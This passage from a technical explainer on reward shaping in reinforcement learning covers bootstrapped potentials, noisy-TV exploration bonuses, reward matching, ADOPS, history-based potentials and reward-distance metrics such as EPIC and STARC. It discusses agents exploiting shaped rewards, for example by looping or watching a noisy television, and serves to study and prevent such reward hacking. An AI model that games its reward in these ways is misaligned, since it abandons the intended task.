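A designer who has no good guess can use the agent's current one. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, set the potential to the agent's latest estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a scale η:

Φ(s) = η max Q(s, a)

The potential improves as the agent learns, but this creates a feedback loop because the agent's estimates affect the rewards it learns them from. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that no fixed potential would produce the same updates, so Wiewiora's equivalence does not apply.

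When the estimates are stored in a table, they provably converge and still favour the best action if the scale η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). With a discount factor of 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005. The experiments on Atari games used scales from 0.5 to 10, so even the smallest was about a hundred times the limit.

The limit comes from a worst case. If V(s) is the agent's estimate for a state, the target for each update is r − ηV(s) + γ(1 + η)V(s′). Suppose γ is 0.99 and η is 2. If V(s) is too low by 1 and V(s′) is too high by 1, the target is too high by 2 + 2.97 = 4.97, so the error grows. If both estimates are too high by 1, the target is too high by only 0.97, slightly less than the 0.99 it would be without shaping. Large scales may therefore work when errors in neighbouring states tend to have the same sign, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

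Adamczyk and colleagues trained a DQN on 40 Atari games, with five runs for each of six positive scales. The best scale for each game raised the score by more than 10% in 21 games and lowered it in 6. This probably overstates the benefit, because they chose the scale from the same results they used to measure the gain.

DQN also learns from stored experience, which complicates shaping when the potential changes. Bahrpeyma explains that updating only one of the two potentials in a stored shaping term breaks the cancellation. Recomputing both with the current estimates restores a proper potential difference, but the critic must still learn from rewards that keep changing.

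### Which of these failures are exploitation

A useful check for exploitation is whether the bad behaviour really has a higher shaped return, with the same discounting that the agent uses.

| Failure | Does the bad behaviour have the higher shaped return? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Looping for a progress-only bonus | Yes, about 1.8 against 1.06 for an agent next to the goal | Exploitation |
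| Early deaths in lava | No, death forgoes the task reward | Poor exploration, made worse by the potential |
| Returning to a state where a run timed out | No, the shaping total is the same for every run | Implementation fault in handling the time limit |
| Avoiding good actions in Cart Pole | No, apart from a possible gain on the first action | Implementation fault, a potential that depends on actions |
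| Looping with a shortest-path potential | No, about 0.96 against 1.8 | Unknown |

The humanoid that held its posture instead of running well is probably a similar case to the progress-only bonus, since it gave up task reward to collect a direct shaping reward. The trading agents are a different case because their shaped reward still favoured the calculated solution, and their weak critics suggest a problem with learning.

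The difference affects what a designer should do next. A better learner can overcome poor exploration, but if the reward has a progress-only bonus, it will just collect that bonus more efficiently. Training logs commonly show undiscounted totals, which can mislead a designer about the cause of a failure. In the failed shortest-path runs, these totals made looping appear to yield more reward than reaching the goal, and a designer who relied on them might have replaced a reward that already favoured the goal.

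## Rewriting bonuses so that they cancel

A designer can repair a one-way progress bonus by adding the missing penalties, because the bonus already comes from a potential. Exploration bonuses usually don't come from a potential. In a common kind, the agent trains a model to predict what will happen next and earns reward whenever the prediction is wrong. Familiar places become predictable, so the agent gains more by going somewhere new.

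In 2018, Yuri Burda and co-authors put a television that showed random images into a simulated maze. An agent rewarded for surprise got stuck in front of it, because no amount of experience makes random images predictable. Forbes and colleagues mention a programmer who accidentally ran into a version of this problem while training an agent to play *Pokémon*, where the images of bushes are naturally noisy.

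*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) recreates the noisy television in a small world of eight states in a row, numbered 0 to 7. The agent starts at 0 and can step left, step right or watch television. Only state 7 gives a task reward. In states 1 and 2, watching moves the agent to one of those two states at random. In the other states, watching has no effect. A model predicts whichever next state has been most frequent so far, and the agent earns a bonus when the prediction is wrong. One visit is enough to make any other transition predictable, but the model's predictions about watching television in states 1 and 2 are still wrong half the time. If each error earns a bonus of 2, the agent collects an average of 1 per step for as long as it watches there. With bonuses of that size or larger, agents reliably learned to watch television and earned almost no task reward.

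Researchers use the term "intrinsic motivation" for general-purpose bonuses, such as those for surprise or novelty. The usual remedy for their side effects is to shrink the bonus until the bad behaviour disappears, but this can make the bonus less useful and does not generally guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Subtracting the closest potential-based term doesn't work either, because that calculation needs a fixed reward for each transition, and the surprise bonus for the same transition falls as the model learns.

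### Potentials that change during training

In 2012, Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended potential-based shaping to potentials that change over time. Their shaping term, as Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, present it, is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time at which the agent arrived in state s, and t′ is the time at which it arrives in s′. The potential is evaluated once per visit, on arrival, and the same number is subtracted when the agent leaves, so the sum along a run telescopes as before and the set of optimal policies stays the same. Devlin and Kudenko also proved that such terms preserve the Nash equilibria of problems with several agents, which are the combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Lidayan and colleagues point out that the 2012 proof doesn't cover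 tasks that end. In those tasks, the potential still has to be zero at the end of each run.

The arrival rule matters whenever a state's potential changes while the agent is in it. In the two-state world, suppose A has a potential of 0 and B has a potential of 1 when the agent enters it, so the agent receives 0.9. If B's potential falls to 0.2 while the agent is there, the term must still subtract 1 when the agent leaves. If it subtracted 0.2 instead, the agent would gain 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.72 from the loop.

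Replay can bring this error back even when every stored reward was correct. Suppose the agent's memory contains a move into B from an early run, with a shaping reward of 0.9, and a move out of B from a late run, with a shaping reward of −0.2. Each reward was cancelled by another in its own run. But Q-learning links transitions from different runs when it estimates the value of a loop, so it can combine these two into a discounted total of 0.72, which no run could have earned. If B's potential had risen between the runs instead of falling, the same loop would seem to lose reward. As with DQN, recomputing both potentials removes the mismatch. Bahrpeyma finds that existing theory offers only limited guidance on how changing shaping terms interact with replay, neural networks and bootstrapping.

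### Advice that fades out

A person who wants to help an agent can usually say which actions are good, but rarely has a potential to offer. In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and co-authors proposed a way to turn such advice into one, called dynamic potential-based advice. Let A(s, a) be the reward the adviser gives for taking action a in state s. While the agent learns the task, it also learns a potential for each state and action by treating the negative of the advice as a reward:

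Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β[−A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)]

Here β is a learning rate and a′ is the agent's next action. Once Φ has settled, the bracketed term averages zero, so γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals A(s, a) on average. The shaping term is then a difference in potential that also matches the advice.

Five years later, Behboudian and colleagues, with Harutyunyan as a co-author, showed that this method can change which policy is best. As with the Cart Pole bonuses that penalized good actions, the shaping terms add up to −Φ(s, a), which depends on the action. The 2015 paper's proposed solution, starting all potentials at zero, works only for the agent's first action. After that, the agent has to add the current Φ(s, a) back to its estimate for each action before choosing one.

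Behboudian and colleagues tested both versions in a two-by-two grid. When a bad adviser rewarded every move away from the goal, agents using the 2015 method never settled on the best route, even with more exploration, while agents using the corrected version did. But when a good adviser rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected version learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Positive advice makes the potentials more and more negative, and, as in the replay example, the two potentials that should cancel come from different times. The agent's value estimates contain older potentials, while the correction adds the latest and most negative ones, so it subtracts too much from the actions the adviser recommended.

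Behboudian and colleagues therefore gave up on converting the advice and proposed policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES). The agent learns its estimates Q from the task reward alone and keeps Φ separate. When it exploits what it has learned, it chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Since Φ accumulates the negative of the advice, subtracting it favours recommended actions. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each run until it reaches zero. From then on the advice has no influence, and the agent will find the best policy if it would have done so without advice.

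In the small grid, agents with PIES found the best route despite the bad adviser. With good advice, they also learned faster than agents without advice in a 20-by-20 grid and in Cart Pole. The method's weakness is that the designer must choose how fast the advice fades. The researchers tuned this speed separately for each adviser, and in the small grid it worked best to fade bad advice over 5 runs and good advice over 50. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is wouldn't know which speed to choose.

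### Taking the bonus back

Another approach gives the agent its bonus and later takes it back. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, introduced a version called potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM). If Fₜ is the bonus at step t, and T is the last step of the run, the agent receives

F′ₜ = Fₜ at every step before T

F′ₜ = −(F₀/γᵀ + F₁/γᵀ⁻¹ + … + Fₜ₋₁/γ) at the last step, where t = T

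The rewritten bonus subtracts each earlier bonus at the end of the run, divided by γ once for every step in between. Dividing by γ offsets the discounting, so the rewritten bonus has a discounted total of zero over every complete run.

The method comes from the observation that any bonus is almost a difference in potential. Let Uₜ be the discounted sum of all bonuses from step t to the end of the run. The bonus at step t is then Fₜ = Uₜ − γUₜ₊₁, which is a difference in potential if the potential is −Uₜ. Uₜ is unknown during the run, but it isn't needed because the agent receives only the difference. The problem is the remainder at the end, which the last step corrects for.

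In the longer paper *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes and colleagues generalise this to generalized reward matching (GRM), which lets the designer choose when to take each bonus back:

F′ₜ = Fₜ − sum over i ≤ t of m(t, i) × Fᵢ/γᵗ⁻ⁱ

The matching function m(t, i) is the share of the bonus from step i that the method subtracts at step t. For each bonus, the shares must add up to 1, and the method cannot subtract a bonus before the agent receives it. Subtracting all the bonuses on the last step gives PBIM. Subtracting each bonus immediately also meets both conditions, but leaves no bonus to guide the agent.

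Suppose an agent watches television for two steps, earning a surprise bonus of 1 each time, and then takes two steps to a goal with a task reward of 1. The steps to the goal earn no bonus, and the discount factor is 0.9. The table shows the original bonus and two ways of cancelling it.

| Step | Discount | Original bonus | Repaid on the last step | Repaid one step later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
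| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1/0.9 = −0.11 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 1/0.9 = −1.11 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0 | −(1/0.729 + 1/0.81) = −2.61 | 0 |
| Discounted total | | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |

The agent that watches first reaches the goal on the fourth step, so the goal is worth 0.73 to it. An agent that goes straight to the goal arrives on the second step and earns 0.9. With the original bonus, watching first has a return of 2.63, which is much higher. With either form of repayment, its return is 0.73, so going straight to the goal is better.

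The guarantee holds only if runs end and the bonus at each step does not depend on the agent's later actions. Then, at any point in a run, the remaining rewritten bonuses add up to minus the earlier bonuses that have not yet been cancelled, and no further action can change that total. Most exploration bonuses qualify. The main exception is empowerment, which rewards an agent for reaching states where its future actions have a large influence. Within these limits, Forbes and colleagues prove that every potential-based term that satisfies their condition for preserving the optimum is also a case of reward matching.

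### Keys, doors and cliffs

Forbes and colleagues tested reward matching in a small grid world where an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agent learned with PPO and received a bonus of α/n on each tile, where n is the number of visits during the current run. This bonus can reward delay. With a discount factor of 0.995, waiting one step reduces the value of the goal by at most 0.005. If α is 0.025, waiting on a tile the agent has visited once adds a bonus of 0.025/2 = 0.0125, and the bonus for waiting stays above 0.005 through the fourth visit.

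With these settings, agents without a bonus did not learn the task. Agents with the original bonus took 6.1 million training steps to settle and then averaged 62.0 steps per run. The table shows the results with repayment, both for the raw bonus and for a version that first subtracts the average bonus.

| Repayment | Training steps, raw | Run length, raw | Training steps, average subtracted | Run length, average subtracted |
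|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the last step | Did not learn | 634.7 | 1.3 million | 51.2 |
| After 10 steps | 1.2 million | 37.6 | 1.2 million | 38.0 |
| After 1 step | 5.9 million | 35.7 | 1.7 million | 37.5 |

Repaying the raw bonuses on the last step failed because they were all positive, so the repayment made the last reward very negative. Over a run of 640 steps, the repayment for the first bonus is about 25 times the bonus itself. A successful run ends at the goal, so the agent receives this penalty just as it succeeds. Subtracting the average bonus from each bonus makes both the bonuses and the repayment close to zero on average.

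Cancelling each bonus after one step has a different drawback. If two neighbouring steps have about the same bonus F, the agent receives F − F/γ, a small penalty that is largest in the unfamiliar places the bonus was meant to make attractive. A delay of 10 steps avoided both problems in this experiment, but the theory gives no reason to prefer that number. The experiment also appears to rest on one training run per method and setting, with 16 copies of the environment in parallel, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between runs. When the discount factor was 0.99, agents learned the task even without a bonus, and all methods ended up with episodes of 36 to 37 steps.

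A second experiment tested whether reward matching can protect an agent from a bonus it doesn't need. A Q-learning agent walked along a cliff edge to a goal 13 steps away. Its bonus came from random network distillation (RND), which rewards observations for which one network poorly predicts the output of a second, fixed network with random weights. Without a bonus, agents found the best path in about 500 runs. With the original bonus, they took about 4,000 runs to earn similar rewards. Subtracting the average bonus and cancelling the bonus later made learning almost as fast as without a bonus. In the final tests, however, only the agents without a bonus and those whose bonus was cancelled after one step took the best path every time. The other rewritten bonuses also preserve the optimum, but some agents trained with them had not reached it after 5,000 runs.

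The researchers then widened the grid to 50 columns, expecting exploration bonuses to become necessary. Agents without a bonus still did as well in the final tests as the best agents with one.

### Correcting a bonus only where it changes a decision

Reward matching cancels the whole bonus, including any part that agrees with the task. It would cancel even a harmless copy of the task reward. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADOPS, a method that leaves such a bonus alone. ADOPS changes a bonus only if the bonus would make the agent prefer an action that is worse for the task, or avoid one that is at least as good.

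The agent needs separate estimates for the task reward and the bonus. Let V(s) be the expected task return from state s under the current policy, Q(s, a) the same after taking action a first, and B(s) the expected discounted sum of future bonuses. ADOPS compares what the agent can expect from the state overall with what it can expect from the action:

gap = [V(s) + B(s)] − [Q(s, a) + F + γB(s′)]

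It then adds a correction to the bonus F:

- If Q(s, a) is below V(s), the correction is the smaller of 0 and gap − ε, where ε is a tiny positive number.
- If Q(s, a) is at least V(s), the correction is the larger of 0 and the gap.

Suppose the agent expects a task return of 10 and future bonuses of 2, for a total of 12. Watching television would lower the task return to 9, but the agent would receive a bonus of 3 now and, after discounting, 1.8 later. The total would be 13.8, so the gap is −1.8. ADOPS cuts the immediate bonus from 3 to just under 1.2, so the total for watching television falls just below 12. If the immediate bonus had been 1, the total would have been 11.8 and ADOPS would have left the bonus unchanged.

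This method works in endless tasks and with bonuses that depend on later actions, but it assumes accurate value estimates and a learning algorithm that settles only on stable policies. A policy is stable if changing one action in one state never gives a policy that the agent would clearly prefer. Under these assumptions, any policy that training settles on is optimal for the task. An ideal version would preserve the set of optimal policies directly, but it requires the values of the best policy, which designers rarely know.

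Forbes and colleagues tested ADOPS in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very sparse rewards. Agents often need an exploration bonus to find any reward there, but those trained with one such bonus, RND, tend to seek out danger, a habit known as "dancing with skulls". All agents learned with PPO and an RND bonus, and most methods had 20 training runs.

With PBIM, the agent almost immediately settled on standing still and never earned a point. Each of PBIM's two versions was trained only once, but the cause is almost certainly the size of the penalty that cancels an early bonus. An episode can last 4,500 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty at the end of an episode that long must be more than 10¹⁹ times the bonus to cancel it. Reward matching worked best with a delay of one step, but even then the agent scored significantly worse than with the original bonus.

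The researchers adapted PIES to fade out the bonus itself by the middle of training. Agents trained this way did well at first, but their scores fell as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. The early success may have had little to do with the method, because fading lowers the weight of the bonus, and other runs suggested that the standard weight was too high.

All three versions of ADOPS scored significantly higher than PIES and reward matching, but only one significantly outscored the original bonus (p = 0.038). That version phases the correction in gradually because the value estimates are unreliable early in training. The ADOPS formula gives it an advantage in such a game. Until the agent finds a task reward, accurate estimates of task value would be equal for all actions, so the second rule would apply everywhere, and that rule can raise a bonus but never lower it. The experiment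 compared only scores, so it doesn't show that any agent reached an optimal policy.

### Potentials over everything the agent has seen

Lidayan and colleagues object to taking back an exploration bonus at the end of a run, because what the agent has learned is still useful in the next one. They suggest using a potential that measures how much useful information the agent has gathered. To do this, they include the agent's entire history of observations, actions and rewards in its state. The resulting problem is a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), and a policy for it is a complete learning algorithm, since it specifies what to do after any history.

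The paper's example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating gives a reward of 21 per step. A nearby bush has a 10% chance of offering 150 per step and otherwise offers nothing. Moving between the plants gives a reward of −5. With a discount factor of 0.95, eating the weed forever is worth 21/0.05 = 420. Moving to the bush and staying there even if it is empty is worth 280 on average. Trying the bush once and returning to the weed if the bush is empty is worth 600 on average. Many common algorithms compare only fixed policies such as the first two, so they undervalue exploration. A bonus for information can correct this, but it goes wrong when it rewards information that cannot increase the agent's return, such as the next image on a noisy television.

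If hₜ is the history up to step t, the shaping term is

F(hₜ) = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

where φ gives a potential to each history. Lidayan and colleagues prove separate results for two kinds of learning.

The first concerns meta-learning, in which an outer algorithm trains an inner one to learn well across many tasks. Only the outer algorithm receives the shaping reward. The original theorem carries over in full. A shaping term preserves the optimal learning algorithms in every such problem exactly when it has this form, and an inner algorithm that is within some margin of optimal with shaping is within the same margin without it.

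In their test, an inner agent had ten pulls on two levers, one of which paid out 90% of the time and the other 10%. The outer algorithm at first produced agents that switched levers too often. The researchers defined a potential as the number of times the agent had pulled whichever lever paid out first. Shaping with this potential corrected the switching sooner and still led to the best strategy. When the researchers gave the same number directly as a bonus, the agents never reached the best strategy. If the bad lever paid out first, an agent earned the most shaped reward by continuing to pull it.

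In ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy for one task, a potential over histories is not automatically safe. The discounted final potential stays in the return when a run ends, and the agent can influence it by gathering information. Setting the final potential to zero would take back the bonus, which Lidayan and colleagues want to avoid. They instead require that the potential never decrease during training and never exceed a fixed limit. Its total rise is then limited, so for any chosen ε, there is a point in training after which the potential rises by less than ε. From then on, any policy the algorithm produces that maximises the shaped return has a task return within ε of the best.

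The theorem doesn't specify when that point comes. The proof also assumes that all runs have the same length. If a run ends early, the agent must immediately receive all the shaping rewards it would have received if its history had stayed unchanged for the remaining steps.

Mountain Car shows the difference between a potential over states and one over histories. When the researchers directly rewarded the car for its distance from the lowest point in the valley, agents learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using the same distance as a potential over states preserved the best policy but did not help, possibly because the agent lost reward each time the car rolled back. A third version, with a potential over histories, used a smoothed record of the greatest distance so far in training. Rolling back does not lower this record, and these agents learned to reach the goal sooner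 than agents without shaping.

Lidayan and colleagues also used their approach to repair the surprise bonus in the eight-state world, splitting it into two potentials. The first depends only on the current state and measures how badly a fixed model predicts it, which draws the agent towards unfamiliar places. The second depends on the history and records the best accuracy the learning model has reached on a fixed set of transitions. Watching television cannot keep raising this accuracy. In 20 training runs, agents with the new bonus found the reward in state 7 sooner than agents without one, and they did not end up in front of the television. However, the researchers wrote the fixed model and chose the set of transitions by hand. In a larger environment, a designer would have to build both from the agent's experience and update them between runs.

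### What each guarantee covers

| Method | What it guarantees | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Time-varying potentials | Same set of optimal policies | The potential added on arrival is the one subtracted on departure |
| PIES | Learning ends on the task reward alone | The advice fades out before training ends |
| PBIM and reward matching | Same set of optimal policies | Runs end, and bonuses do not depend on later actions |
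| ADOPS | The policy on which training settles is optimal | Accurate value estimates and an algorithm that settles on stable policies |
| Potentials over histories, meta-learning | Same set of optimal learning algorithms | Only the outer algorithm receives the shaping reward |
| Potentials over histories, ordinary learning | Near-optimal policies after enough training | The potential is bounded and never decreases, and runs have equal length |

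"Optimal" in this table always means optimal under the task reward, including any mistakes in it.

These guarantees don't cover the agent's behaviour during training, and some temporary misdirection is deliberate in reward matching. A bonus that cancels can guide an agent only until the agent learns that it cancels. Forbes and colleagues therefore see a long delay before cancellation as an advantage, because it makes it harder for the agent to discover that the bonus brings no lasting gain. During the delay, an agent can watch television for the same reason as before, since its value estimates include the bonus but not yet the cancellation.

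## Testing a shaped reward before training on it

Many bonuses have none of these guarantees, so a designer who uses one needs another way to check whether it has changed what the agent should do. The usual way is to train an agent and watch it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this can mislead. A good reward may look bad because the algorithm failed to learn from it, and the test can miss a bad reward's mistakes if they happen not to matter in the test environment. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent goes to A, as it should. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst outcome.

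Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed comparing reward functions directly, without training anything. For a shaped reward, the obvious comparison is with the task reward.

### Why the raw numbers mislead

The simplest way to compare two rewards is to take their difference on every transition, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. In the two-state world, with its discount factor of 0.9, suppose a designer adds a potential-based term with a potential of 0 for A and 100 for B. The term is 90 for moving from A to B, −10 for staying in B and −100 for moving from B to A, so the distance between the task reward and the shaped reward is about 135, even though both rank all policies identically. A tiny reward and its negative are close together by this measure but rank policies in opposite orders.

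A useful comparison of rewards must ignore differences that cannot affect the ranking. The methods below rewrite each reward in a canonical form in which potential-based terms cancel. They then divide it by its size, so that multiplying a reward by a positive number makes no difference, and measure the distance between the results. They compute the canonical form using averages, which can be estimated from samples. Subtracting the closest potential-based term also gives a canonical form, but it requires fitting a potential to all the states at once.

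### EPIC: averaging over all states

Gleave and colleagues called their method Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Its canonical form is

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, U, Y) − R(s, U, Y) − γR(X, U, Y)]

X and Y are states and U is an action, all drawn independently from distributions the designer chooses. Averaging R(s, U, Y) gives the expected reward for going from s to a random state. A potential-based term lowers every reward for leaving s by Φ(s), so it lowers this average by the same amount, and subtracting the average cancels Φ(s). The average for s′ cancels the potential of the next state in the same way, and the last average removes what remains of the potential-based term, along with any constant in the reward.

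If states A and B are equally likely, the bonus of 1 for moving from A to B gives an average reward of 0.5 for a transition from A, 0 for a transition from B and 0.25 overall. The canonical reward for moving from A to B is therefore 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.275.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a sample of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

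D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 1 for exactly opposite ones and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so this step includes the normalisation.

EPIC does not need the transition probabilities. It includes rewards for transitions that cannot happen in the training environment, because another environment might allow them. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, two rewards in a nine-cell grid have the same best policy if every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, one of them makes it worth accepting a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of falling into a cell with a penalty of 4. A trial run without slipping could not reveal this difference, but the EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

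Gleave and colleagues also prove a bound on the regret, under the reference reward R, of following the best policy for the other reward:

regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the size of the reference reward. K describes the sample's coverage. At any step, neither reward's best policy may make a transition more than K times as often as it occurs in the sample. If either policy makes a transition that the sample lacks, no such K exists and the bound does not apply.

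The bound is very loose. In the two-state world, with the four transitions equally common in the sample, K is 4 and 1/(1 − γ) is 10, so the bound is 640 × ‖R‖ × D. No policy can lose more than 10. Even if we take ‖R‖ to be the root mean square of the task reward, which is 0.5, the bound is below 10 only when D is below about 0.03.

### DARD: keeping to transitions that can happen

Using impossible transitions causes trouble when the reward comes from a neural network. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The network's training data contain nothing like it, so its output there is arbitrary. Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws next states from a model of the environment:

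C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, U, Y′) − R(s, U, Y) − γR(Y, U, Y′)]

Now Y is a state that could follow s, and Y′ is one that could follow s′. Potential-based terms cancel as before, and the distance again comes from the correlation. The designer needs a transition model, which can be learned. Wulfe and colleagues give no bound on regret.

One test of EPIC and DARD used Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to touch a target. One network learned its reward from numerical labels and another from comparisons between runs. Agents trained on these two rewards had average true returns of 82.3 and 32.8, respectively. With a sample of random actions, the EPIC distances from the true reward were 0.182 and 0.165, so the much worse reward looked slightly better. The DARD distances, 0.050 and 0.064, put the rewards in the right order, but such a small difference gives little indication of how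 badly the second agent would do.

DARD still includes some impossible transitions, because its last average pairs a neighbour of s with a neighbour of s′. In a grid, those two cells can be three steps apart. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, since small errors in the reward then dominate the comparison. They give the example of robots with short time steps and a penalty for distance to the goal, a common kind of shaping.

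### STARC: subtracting the value of a fixed policy

Skalse and colleagues proposed a family of methods called Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC). A STARC canonical form has to remove potential-based terms and also shifts of reward between an action's possible next states that leave its average unchanged, as in the fair coin toss. Their main example is value-adjusted levelling (VAL):

C(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s)

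The average is over the next states that action a can lead to. V is the value function of a fixed policy, calculated with the reward being tested. Any policy will do, as long as it is the same for both rewards. The result measures how much better or worse each action is than following the fixed policy for that step.

In the two-state world, let the fixed policy flip a fair coin at every step to decide whether to stay or move. With the bonus for moving from A to B, its values satisfy

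V(A) = 0.5 × [1 + 0.9V(B)] + 0.5 × 0.9V(A)

V(B) = 0.5 × 0.9V(A) + 0.5 × 0.9V(B)

The solution is V(A) = 2.75 and V(B) = 2.25. The canonical reward is therefore 1 + 0.9 × 2.25 − 2.75 = 0.275 for moving from A to B and 0.9 × 2.75 − 2.75 = −0.275 for staying in A.

Now add a potential-based term with potentials of 0 for A and 1 for B. V(A) is still 2.75, but V(B) falls by 1 to 1.25. The rewards change and the canonical form does not:

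| Transition | Bonus | Canonical form | Bonus plus potential-based term | Canonical form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | −0.275 | 0 | −0.275 |
| Move from A to B | 1 | 0.275 | 1.9 | 0.275 |
| Stay in B | 0 | −0.225 | −0.1 | −0.225 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | 0.225 | −1 | 0.225 |

The same happens with any potential Φ. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward and lowers the fixed policy's value in each state s by Φ(s). In the formula, γV(s′) falls by γΦ(s′) and −V(s) rises by Φ(s), which exactly cancels the term added to the reward.

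EPIC gives the same four numbers here because the coin makes both states equally likely to come next. The two methods give different results when some moves are impossible or more likely than others.

The distance between two rewards is the Euclidean distance between their canonical forms after each is divided by its size. The canonical form of the task reward, in the order of the table, is −0.225, 0.225, 0.725 and −0.725. Adding the bonus changes it to −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The distance between the two rewards is 0.48, on a scale from 0 to 2. If staying in B earned 0.4 instead of 1, the same bonus would make shuttling the best policy, and the distance would be 1.04.

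### Bounds on the worst case

A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically. Otherwise, it limits the worst-case regret from both sides. Let J₁ be the return under the reference reward and J₂ the return under the other reward. The worst-case regret W is the largest possible loss J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) when an agent switches from π₁ to a policy π₂ that is at least as good under the other reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that

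L × range × d ≤ W ≤ U × range × d

where d is the distance and the range is the difference between the best and worst returns under the reference reward. L and U are positive constants that depend on the environment and on the version of STARC, but not on the rewards.

This standard is strict because it covers switches between any two policies, including ones far from the optimum. In the two-state world with the bonus, suppose an agent starts in A, leaves with a probability of 10% at each step and then stays in B. Its task return is 4.7 and its shaped return is 5.3. An agent that shuttles forever has the same shaped return but a task return of zero. Switching to shuttling therefore lowers the task return by 4.7, out of a range of 9, which is the largest loss any switch can cause without lowering the shaped return. A perfect learner would still end up in B and lose no task return.

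The theorem shows that L and U exist but doesn't give their values, so a distance of 0.48 does not mean that an agent could lose 48% of the range. A designer who wants such a figure has to work out the constants for the particular environment.

Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's bound on regret is relative to the size of the reward, which can be huge even when the choice of policy hardly affects the return. For example, if two rewards rank policies in opposite orders, adding the same fair coin toss worth plus or minus 1,000 to both makes them almost perfectly correlated. Their EPIC distance is then close to zero, even though they still rank policies in opposite orders. EPIC can also give a positive distance to two rewards that rank policies identically in every environment.

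They object that DARD's canonical form can differ from the original reward by more than a potential-based term, so it is unclear whether the two rank policies the same way. Applying the formula twice can also give a different result from applying it once.

They then compared the methods on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. For each method, they correlated its results with the regret of following one reward's best policy instead of the other's.

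| Method | What it needs besides the two rewards | Regret bound | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | A broad sample of transitions | Upper, relative to the size of the reward | 0.778 |
| DARD | A sample and a transition model | None | 0.782 |
| STARC with VAL | The values of a fixed policy and samples from the environment | Upper and lower, relative to the range of returns | 0.856 |

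How size and distance are measured can matter more than the canonical form. Summing absolute differences instead of squares for both raised the last figure to 0.873. Using the largest single entry instead, with a weighted version for the normalisation, lowered EPIC's correlation to 0.052.

In problems this small, a designer could calculate the best policy for each reward. Larger problems require estimates, which can be poor. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a version that differed only by a potential-based term. The distance should have been 0, but the estimate was about 0.9. For the exact negative of the true reward, the estimate was 1.7 instead of 2. They suspect that the method adds up absolute errors, so noise can only increase the distance. The estimates still put the five test rewards in the expected order, which would help a designer choose among candidates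 but not decide whether any is safe.

### A trusted reference and the right sample

All three methods need a reference reward that the designer trusts. The task reward can serve as one if the designer only wants to know whether shaping has changed the incentives. If the task reward is wrong, as with the sensor that counted covered dirt as clean, a shaped reward at a distance of zero from it has the same flaw.

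*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, by Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), replaces the reference reward with human judgement. A person picks the better run in each of many pairs, and the researchers check whether that run also has the higher return. Without ties, the score is the number of agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. Eight agreements in ten pairs give a score of 0.6. If the runs are endless and start in the same way, potential-based shaping leaves the score unchanged.

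In a follow-up experiment, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All 11 could see the returns of example runs, and six also saw the score. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of test runs, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was significant (p = 0.042), but with so few people its size is very uncertain. The score covers only runs that someone has judged, so an exploit that appears in none of them cannot lower it.

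The reward distances have the same weakness. To demonstrate this, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze where the agent has to go around a wall. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The table shows each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward on two samples of transitions, and the true return of agents trained on it.

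| Reward | Distance, random actions | Distance, random and expert actions | Return after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from numerical labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
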